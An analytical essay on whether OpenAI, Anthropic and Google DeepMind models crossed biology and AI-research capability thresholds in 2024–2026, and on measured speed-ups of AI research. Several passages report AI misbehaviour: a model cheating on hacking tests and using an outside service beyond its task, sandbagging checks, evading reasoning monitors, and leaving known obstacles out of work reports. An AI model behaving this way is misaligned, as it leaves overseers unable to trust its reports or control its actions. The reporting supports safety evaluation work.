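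The gain on the protein test looks larger than the others, and two more gains of that size would reach the threshold. But a version of Astra trained not to refuse requests scored only 0.35 on the same test, so part of the gain may be noise. On cell entry, that version scored 0.45, only slightly better than the main model, so refusals probably don't explain the low scores.

Passing these tests would not show that a model can automate science, either. On the gene-therapy test, the model receives 5,000 labelled examples and predicts the scores of another 1,100. A good data scientist could make progress on that task without an original idea in biology. OpenAI set the thresholds for the other three tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them as it learns more.

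Low scores can also mislead. In an older test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target. Astra scored zero, while random guessing would score about 20%. Yet in November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence, across five targets, that proteins designed by its general-purpose models bound as intended. Designing a protein that binds is a different task from telling five similar candidates apart, and a designer can submit many attempts, but the laboratory result is much closer to useful science than the test was.

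SecureBio found another sign of progress in longer tasks. In one of its tests, a model has to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. A version of GPT-6 Astra without biological safeguards reached 83 percent of the published performance, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The equivalent version of GPT-6.2 Astra ranged from 78 to 107 percent across tasks. These gains are larger than those on the knowledge tests, but building AI tools is largely machine learning work, so the results may reflect AI research ability as much as biological ability.

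### The new tests for GPT-6.2

OpenAI introduced several biology tests with GPT-6.2 Astra that come closer to measuring automated science. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics. EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology. It grades accuracy and novelty separately, so a model cannot score well on novelty just by applying a standard method accurately.

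The third test, by Sequitur Research, simulates several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms. The model has to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance once it starts. These tasks are much closer to the unaided work in OpenAI's Critical definition than predicting a protein's behaviour is. However, the simulation assumes a well-equipped, advanced facility, and a simulated instrument may not fail in all the ways a real one does.

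For now, these tests mainly show what evidence for the argument would look like. OpenAI describes them as exploratory, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists informational assessments separately from the tests used to assess High and Critical. The laboratory simulation has no indicative threshold yet. Bio-Probe is also small. If a model judged 15 of 21 yes-or-no outcomes correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing, to 86 percent.

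A separate exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that expert-level ability is not close. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether an unrestricted version would produce ideas for new threats. They reported that it struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or novel. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so an expert who pushed the model harder might have got more from it. Even so, a model that needs steady direction from an expert to produce original ideas could not replace that expert.

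*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on ordinary biology. It gave them the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them to commit to the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The grading follows what each laboratory actually decided, so an agent with a different but equally good plan would lose marks. Even so, the finding resembles the gap in AI research tests, where models do well once someone else has chosen the problem.

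OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* covers more routine work, with 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks, though models still fall short in some areas. Better performance on such tasks would make models more useful to biologists, but it would not show that they could run a research programme.

Crossing a novice threshold is therefore little evidence about transformative AI, but crossing an expert threshold can be much stronger evidence. A well-supported finding that a model could do a leading specialist's work from start to finish would be strong evidence that its abilities are broad, perhaps as strong as a finding that it could replace an AI research team. However, the ability to do the specialist's work would not directly speed up AI progress, and experiments, trials and factory construction would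 still delay new biological technologies.

If OpenAI places a model at Critical in biology, forecasters will need to know which part of the definition it met. Helping an expert develop a new threat might require only a very good adviser, but completing the engineering cycle unaided would require something close to an automated scientist. Forecasters will also need to know whether OpenAI observed the ability or, as with High, could not rule it out.

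## Which thresholds were crossed from 2024 to 2026

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and determined that it met the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement, which none of OpenAI's previously released models had met. Anthropic came close to its own AI research threshold during the year, but in August it still judged that it was below the threshold.

Both companies changed their thresholds or their tests over this period, so these decisions do not form a consistent series of measurements. The last column of the table marks the changes.

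| Date | Model | Threshold | Decision | Main reason | Rules changed since the company's previous row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Model Autonomy, four levels | Low | Could not act reliably by itself | – |
| January 2025 | OpenAI o3-mini | Model Autonomy, four levels | Medium | Better coding and research engineering | No |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | AI Self-Improvement, High | Not met | Less help than a mid-career engineering assistant | Yes: new category and new levels |
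| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | AI Self-Improvement, High | Not met | As for GPT-5 | Not the threshold |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | AI Self-Improvement, High | Not met | Solved only some hard research bugs; narrow post-training strategies | Yes: tests replaced |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AI Self-Improvement, High | Not met | 78 percent on research debugging, below the indicative threshold | No |
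| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | AI Self-Improvement, High | Met, stated as a finding | Help judged equal to a mid-career engineering assistant | Partly: tests regrouped, threshold probably the same |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | AI Self-Improvement, High | Not met | Help judged to fall short of that | Same rules as GPT-6.2 Astra |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic AI R&D-4 | Not crossed | Could not do all of an entry-level researcher's job | – |
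| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic AI R&D-4 | Not crossed | As for Opus 4 | Not the threshold |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic AI R&D-4 | Not crossed, but harder to rule out | Survey of 16 staff | Not the threshold, but most automated tests had saturated |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's models as of mid-July | Replace the research staff, or double AI progress | Speed-up below 2; private central estimate just under 2 | Estimated effect of AI on research | Yes: threshold replaced in February, reworded in April and July |
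| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind's alert threshold for AI research | Not reached | Best attempts scored 50 to 125 percent of the best human solutions | – |

### The end of general autonomy ratings

OpenAI's first framework covered autonomy and AI research in a single category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI gave o1 the lowest rating in this category in December 2024 and rated o3-mini Medium eight weeks later. The scale stayed the same, so the higher rating reflected a difference between the models, mainly o3-mini's better coding and research engineering. o3-mini did not reach High because it still did poorly on tests of real machine learning research.

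No later model rose above Medium on that scale. When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, it dropped the two lower levels and stopped rating general autonomy. All models below High now get the same "not High" rating, so a model several times as capable as o3-mini could be rated the same as one that can barely write code.

OpenAI still publishes findings about what its models do when they work alone, but outside cybersecurity it no longer uses them to give an autonomy rating. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had given GPT-5.6 Sol an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service, using credentials that were not sensitive, and triggered a security alert at the institute. In the institute's hacking tests, the model attempted to cheat in 12 percent of samples, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5.5. In late September OpenAI added an appendix to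 the GPT-6 Astra card about "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on that model and seem a natural subject for an autonomy rating.

OpenAI recorded no autonomy threshold crossings after April 2025, mostly because it stopped rating its models' autonomy. The lack of crossings is therefore not evidence that its models stopped becoming more autonomous.

### Anthropic's last AI R&D-4 decisions

Anthropic used the same wording of its AI R&D-4 threshold for Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A model crossed the threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely, and Anthropic decided that none of the three could.

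The February 2026 decision on Opus 4.6 was the least secure, because it rested mainly on the staff survey. A forecaster who records only "not crossed" misses the most useful part of the announcement, which is that Anthropic had trouble showing that the model couldn't replace a junior colleague, even with every means of testing it.

Later that month Anthropic dropped the threshold, so it never had to publish a decision on whether later models, starting with Claude Mythos Preview, had crossed it. One of them may well have, though this is a guess based on how hard the February decision was. The absence of a reported crossing is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's models stayed below the old threshold.

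The threshold that replaced AI R&D-4 is much higher, and a model could do every entry-level researcher's job without crossing it. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. If that is right, none of the models it had in mid-July, including Mythos Preview, had met the progress criterion.

This answer depended heavily on how Anthropic read its own threshold. Anthropic calculated that doubling researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by a factor of at most 1.5. If its private central estimate of just under 2 refers to overall progress, as the threshold does, AI must have more than doubled productivity. The February policy could also be read as setting a threshold for productivity, which Anthropic would have crossed by August, but it had ruled out that reading in April.

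The estimate is so close to 2 that a small further acceleration would bring it there, so the August answer may not hold for later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. However, the July wording also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much.

### Nineteen months below High

Every model OpenAI released from April 2025 to November 2026 was below High in AI Self-Improvement. Their time horizons still grew, from a little over two hours for GPT-5 to about five times that for GPT-5.6 Sol, even by METR's lowest estimate. The rating has only two levels, so it doesn't show growth until a model reaches the next level.

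The tests changed too. When OpenAI assessed GPT-5.2, it used four tests of self-improvement:

- OpenAI PRs, in which a model tries to reproduce code changes that OpenAI's own staff had made.
- PaperBench, in which it tries to replicate published AI research.
- MLE-Bench, the older version of the data-science test.
- OPQA, a set of problems that had held up OpenAI's projects.

Of the earlier benchmarks, only MLE-Bench was still in the set by July 2026, and OpenAI had revised it. The scores therefore can't show how much closer GPT-5.6 came to the High threshold than GPT-5.2 had.

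The July and September decisions are easier to compare because OpenAI used the same threshold and the same five tests for both. In July, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol substantially better than GPT-5.5 at speeding up a small training run. But the model could not yet reliably carry out a full post-training plan across different base models and goals.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was not hiding its ability. Its accuracy did not drop when Apollo Research gave it an incentive to answer questions wrongly. In another of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70 percent of samples, which would make it hard to fail the right parts deliberately. Apollo was not running the AI research tests, so these results do not rule out sandbagging on them.

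GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, did better, solving the equivalent of 32 of the 41 research bugs. OpenAI repeated, almost word for word, its July comment that models still solved only some of the difficult bugs.

How close the model came to passing depends on OpenAI's indicative threshold, which must have been above 32 of the 41 bugs. If it was 33, a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would pass 44 percent of the time on a fresh set of 41 similar bugs, so luck could easily have decided the result. If it was 37, or about 90 percent, the same model would pass less than 4 percent of the time, so a later pass would be good evidence of a better model.

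### The High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, the High rating 75 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI "determined" that the model meets the threshold, rather than saying it could not rule this out. This wording is firmer than that of the early biological ratings. But OpenAI also used "determined" in that passage for the High rating in biology, which it had still been treating as precautionary in September, so the wording alone can't show how strong the evidence was.

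Some of the change from "no" to "yes" could be due to a change in method. The September card groups all five tests together. In November OpenAI separated the tests it used to assess High from assessments that were only informational. If that regrouping changed which results counted, the two decisions were based on somewhat different evidence. The definition of High was probably the same, since OpenAI still referred readers to its April 2025 framework in September.

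A better model is still the most likely explanation. GPT-6 Astra had already done well on kernels and improved on its predecessor at debugging, so a modest improvement would have been enough to reach a standard that requires only the equivalent of a good assistant. Mowshowitz found the rating unsurprising.

OpenAI also had less reason to avoid the rating than it would have had a few months earlier. High requires tighter security, which OpenAI had already put in place when it prepared for GPT-6 Astra to reach Critical in cybersecurity. It had encrypted the saved versions of the model, restricted access to them and begun monitoring all work in which the model used tools. It had also made alignment tests a condition of internal use. For GPT-6.2 it added more monitoring, more alignment checks and a threat model for self-improvement. The September card had threat models only for biology and cybersecurity.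 Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for "admitting this rather than dodging" but did not expect the new measures to be enough when they mattered most.

OpenAI's launch announcement shows little sign that the company declared the crossing to advertise a powerful product. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a heading for cybersecurity and several for professional work, but none for AI research.

The rating is also less vulnerable to sandbagging than the earlier decisions not to give it, because a model cannot score well by hiding what it can do. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some experiments it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If it had scored badly, OpenAI would have had to consider whether it was deliberately underperforming.

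Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, a weakness that does bear on the rating. A researcher who isn't told that an experiment ran into trouble may spend days building on a bad result. That lost time reduces the help on which the definition of High depends, but a test that scores only the finished program would miss it.

### Why GPT-6.2 Sol fell short

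OpenAI assessed GPT-6.2 Sol alongside Astra and found that it did not reach High. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because the threshold and date were the same and only the model differed. New tests or a reworded threshold might explain why Astra did better than its predecessor, but not easily why it did better than Sol.

Sol was the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, but in GPT-6.2 it is the cheaper model. OpenAI offers Astra for the hardest projects and describes Sol as an efficient, versatile model for everyday work. Judging from how OpenAI presents the two models, the most likely reason for the split is that Sol is less capable on long, difficult engineering problems, which make up much of OpenAI's testing in this category. Sol's lower cost might let a researcher run more copies at once, but OpenAI's definition includes no rule for comparing many cheaper assistants with one more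 capable one.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the two models have the same ratings in the other categories, Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, so they differ only in AI Self-Improvement. This gives the claim some support, because a threshold that separates a company's best model from its everyday one measures something that the biological threshold no longer measures.

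Sol's ratings also count against using a cybersecurity rating as a stand-in for research ability. Sol is the second OpenAI model, after GPT-6 Astra, to reach the top level for hacking while remaining below the lower level for AI research. These models can attack well-protected systems unaided without being good enough research assistants to meet OpenAI's standard.

### Whether an unreleased model qualified first

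In November, OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was "deploying externally" that meets the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement. In September, it had called GPT-6 Astra "our first model to reach the Critical level" in cybersecurity, a description that covers unreleased models too. The narrower wording in November leaves open the possibility that an internal model had already crossed the High threshold, but doesn't establish that one had. OpenAI might have added "externally" only because companies always have unfinished versions that nobody has formally assessed.

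Even if no earlier model qualified, OpenAI's researchers began to benefit before the release date. OpenAI used both GPT-6.2 models internally before releasing them. It had first restricted internal use of GPT-6 Astra and then made the model more widely available to staff as a coding agent. On 7 August, almost four weeks before the release, it also warned that the model might reach Critical in cybersecurity.

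OpenAI therefore had a model at High by 17 November at the latest. GPT-6.2 Astra could have reached that level weeks earlier, and the true date could be earlier still if another model came first. A few weeks hardly matter to a forecast that spans decades, but they matter more for measuring whether research sped up after the crossing, because the model may already have been helping during part of the "before" period.

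### What remained uncrossed in December 2026

OpenAI's Critical level for AI Self-Improvement was the most important threshold still uncrossed. GPT-6.2 Astra reached only High, so OpenAI had not found it to be a superhuman research scientist or to cause a lasting fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's models had not reached Critical in biology either, but they had in cybersecurity, the only category where they did.

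Anthropic's threshold has only one level. In August the company put itself below the threshold, but its estimate was uncertain enough that it could have been above it, and METR thought the company might already have crossed it. Descriptions of the threshold as uncrossed should mention this uncertainty.

Google DeepMind's 2025 decision that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not crossed a threshold was stronger than either of these, because the model had not reached even the alert threshold. But that decision is little evidence about a system as recent as Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's lower level for AI research also no longer specifies a speed-up, so a later decision could rest on a looser standard. Its higher level, for automation, requires far more than OpenAI required of GPT-6.2 Astra, so crossing it would be much stronger evidence of automated research.

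## Whether AI research has sped up

OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's estimate that AI had not quite doubled the pace of the company's research are judgments about work inside the two companies. If they are right, the effects should show in how researchers there spend their days and in how fast their models improve. AI writes code that lets researchers run more experiments, and some of those experiments produce useful findings that make the next model better. A large gain at one stage can lead to only a small gain at the next, since extra code may be padding, extra experiments may test trivial variations, and a real finding may improve a model only slightly.

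Most of the evidence on the early stages comes from AI companies, which choose what to publish. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, called an October 2026 report "a rare look" at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI.

### Code written

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim in May that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. This share doesn't measure how much time anyone saved. Suppose a researcher used to spend a quarter of the day writing code. Handing over 80 percent of that work frees a fifth of the day, so the researcher can do 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as much work, before subtracting the time spent checking the model's code.

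Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per day seems to imply a larger effect. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree.

The estimated gain in research output depends on coding's share of the work and on how much code AI needs to do the same job. In one common model, if coding accounts for a share *a* of a researcher's output, eight times as much code multiplies that output by 8^*a*. Output doubles if *a* is one third, but rises only about 1.5-fold if *a* is one fifth. If AI also uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the gain with *a* at one third falls from 2-fold to about 1.6-fold.

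Poor code quality is less of a concern for this figure than for benchmark scores. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Anthropic counts only merged code, so its figure already excludes changes that its staff rejected.

Staff estimates are higher still. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if its technical staff worked four times as fast in exchange, including in meetings and when thinking about what to try next. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

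### Hours of agent work

OpenAI's most quoted figure comes from its *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for example by running code and reading the results. Until June, OpenAI's agents had run for fewer hours in total than its researchers had worked.

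OpenAI adds up the time its agents spend running and counts every eight hours as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent workdays for each eight-hour human workday equal 24.8 hours of agent time. A researcher can reach that total by leaving six agents running for a little over four hours each.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the figure as three days of "research output" for each human day, but that counts the labour agents supply rather than the progress they make. An hour counts the same whether the agent solves the problem, follows a dead end or repeats another agent's work. The figure would fall if a better model did the same work in half the time. The same weakness affects a similar measure that The Decoder reported in July, the amount of text models generated per OpenAI researcher, which more than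 doubled with GPT-5.6.

These figures are better evidence that researchers find agents useful. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. At the start of the year, the median researcher used agents only modestly. Researchers don't pay for this computing themselves, so they can more easily run agents of doubtful value, but they probably wouldn't have changed how they work so much for tools that didn't help.

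OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, on both easy and hard tasks. However, the classifier could judge only tasks with a clear outcome, which probably suit agents best. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed a researcher to step in at least once.

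### METR's trials with developers

A randomised trial can measure how much time AI saves without relying on anyone's impression. METR began its latest trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers then recorded how long each task took. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

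| Trial | Developers | Time per task with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From August 2025, newly recruited | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |
| From August 2025, returning from the first trial | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |

Taking 18 percent less time per task means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both of the newer intervals include zero effect, so the trial alone does not establish that AI helped. METR still thinks that AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates are likely a lower bound.

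The main reason is that the study was missing the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some developers withheld tasks, and others declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. Others had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

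The slowdown in the first trial is real evidence, but it comes from an unusual case. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers had an average of five years' experience on the mature projects they were working on. People who know a codebase that well have less to gain from a tool without that knowledge. They also mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which predate Anthropic's first ASL-3 release.

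The newest result mostly reflects the tools of late 2025, and the developers were not researchers at an AI company, so it gives little reason to doubt that OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff were much faster in the autumn of 2026. However, the developers in the first trial misjudged how AI affected their own work, which is a reason to distrust claims based only on how fast people feel. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials and trials with fixed tasks, which would make it harder for developers to avoid working without AI.

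### Experiments run

OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of coding agents, but the company's computing power also grew significantly, and more chips would allow more experiments even if nobody worked faster. The count probably mixes quick checks with large training runs. OpenAI set the record in the same summer that it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

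Better evidence is that OpenAI researchers now make fewer requests for technical help on an internal channel, where they can ask other teams about problems that used to hold up experiments. As far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments also saw attendance drop in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Nobody was trying to produce an impressive number, and the simplest explanation is that agents now solve many of these problems.

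OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they did more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small part of the text they produced. The amount of text is a crude measure of planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while a program takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

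Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading 26 percent of its model research and development. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) explain in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. If the 26 percent refers to work that used to take up researchers' time, and that work now took them no time, they could do at most 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as much. For their productivity to double, they would also have to do the other 74 percent about one and a half times as fast. That seems possible with good tools, but the 26 percent does not show that it has happened.

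The Decoder also reports Anthropic's statement in June that people were making only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. This figure is hard to compare with OpenAI's account because a project contains hundreds of small decisions about what to try next, and a model could make nearly all of them while people made the few that determined whether the project was worth doing.

### Useful findings

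The gains are much harder to find at the next stage. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The answers weren't online, so the agents could not look them up. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables has changed.

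Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for running experiments on AI chips, and internet access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents' papers got a 2 and a 1.

The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for logistics, such as a bug in the software that ran the agents. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents even began with hypotheses much like those of the original authors.

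The agents failed to interpret their experiments correctly. An agent would test a promising idea on a small or artificial dataset, get a poor result and drop the idea for good. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the flaws that the human experts later named. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to choose a better experiment.

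A lack of money does not explain these failures, because both agents left more than half of their allowance unspent. The allowance was about $500 a day, not far below what the median OpenAI researcher was using. The failures were also not specific to one model. Nearly all of them appeared again when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own agent software.

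Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on a different answer to the same question. But they criticized basic faults, such as drawing a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts, and the agents' own reviewing system accepted neither paper in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents did produce minor findings that interested the original authors, and a good researcher might have developed them into something better.

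Kirgis and colleagues used models from the middle of 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 might do better. In these two projects, though, the agents could do nearly all of the engineering but could not make the research succeed. The tests developers use for their AI research thresholds mostly measure engineering.

### Faster capability growth

Despite these weak results on open-ended research, METR's November assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but omitted that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

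That restriction may explain much of the contrast, since benchmarks measure the kind of work models already do well. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement towards a fixed target. Agents could speed up progress a great deal without inventing anything if most of it comes from carrying out known ideas faster, with fewer bugs and on a larger scale. But if it depends mainly on new ideas, the acceleration should fade once researchers have used up the ones they have.

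METR's evidence supports the first possibility, at least for now. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR also thought that causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent therefore applies to the current acceleration, not the whole period.

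Capability growth has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This new method raised scores on many tests at once, though Epoch AI cautioned that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have seen the same speed-up. METR's baseline includes most of this period, so Anthropic's recent pace is fast even compared with already rapid growth. As in 2024, a new method could be part of the explanation.

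The apparent speed-up could also be a single large jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. This is harder to argue when the company's internal models are included, which Mowshowitz says raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, the best evidence against a single jump is hard to check because outsiders can't test those internal models.

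Salvaggio is more suspicious, and points out that METR's assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio describes the assessment as commissioned by Anthropic, although METR took no payment for it. The stronger objection is that Anthropic removed evidence, though that evidence might not have settled the matter. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

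### How well the determinations fit

OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra fits what is known about research at the company. Agents there were already writing code, fixing experiments and finishing tasks that would take a person hours or days, as a good engineering assistant would. A model can be rated High without the research judgment that the agents lacked in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

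On 3 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High. Three days later, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both statements can be true, because a system may finish some long tasks but need so much steering on others that its overall help is less than a mid-career engineer's. OpenAI's figures on how often researchers had to step in support this explanation. But a forecaster who saw only the announcement would have thought OpenAI's models were further along than a forecaster who saw only the rating would have.

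The evidence does not suggest that OpenAI's models have crossed its Critical level without OpenAI noticing. OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which implies that it did not think it had one in September. It also warned that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as its figures on code and experiments.

Anthropic's position is less well supported. In its review of the February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. After the November assessment, Cotra wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz). METR as an organisation said only that this was plausible for the mid-July models.

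METR's published central estimates do not quite reach the threshold, which requires AI to make progress twice as fast as it would be without AI. If Anthropic's progress is running at 1.9 times its earlier pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.18 times the earlier one. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 / 1.18). With the same 80 percent share, reaching the threshold would require about 2.7 times the earlier pace, near the top of METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

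This calculation assumes that the contributions can be added together. It would give a higher answer if human researchers were running out of easier ideas, because the pace without AI would then be lower. An expected doubling also counts, so Anthropic might have to declare the threshold crossed before the measured speed-up reaches 2 if it thinks the recent trend will continue.

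## How faster AI research could lead to transformative AI

METR's published estimates imply that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6. For that to bring transformative AI closer, better models have to take on still more of the research, so that the speed-up lasts or grows. Models then have to become capable at many kinds of work besides AI research sooner than they otherwise would, and people have to use them widely enough to change the economy.

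*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest recent case for taking the argument seriously. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that packs years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

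### How much partial automation achieves

Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of the research work and does it *s* times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old pace. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If a project used to take 100 days and AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast, people still need 20 days for their part and AI needs 8 days for its own. The project now takes 28 days, so research runs about 3.6 times as fast.

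Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted work, treating the novel parts of a job as the share that only people can do. However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1 / (1 − a), which is 5 in the example above. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives a case in which making a fifth of the work 20 times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of only 1.235.

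| Share of research that AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Limit if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 26 percent | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80 percent | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 100 |

The first row uses Anthropic's figure for the share of its model research that Claude led in August 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, the share was 1 percent in March. Automating the first half of research can at most double its speed, but going from 80 to 90 percent automation raises the maximum speedup from 5-fold to 10-fold. AI could therefore do most of the research for some time with only a moderate effect on its speed, which could then rise quickly as AI takes over the last human tasks.

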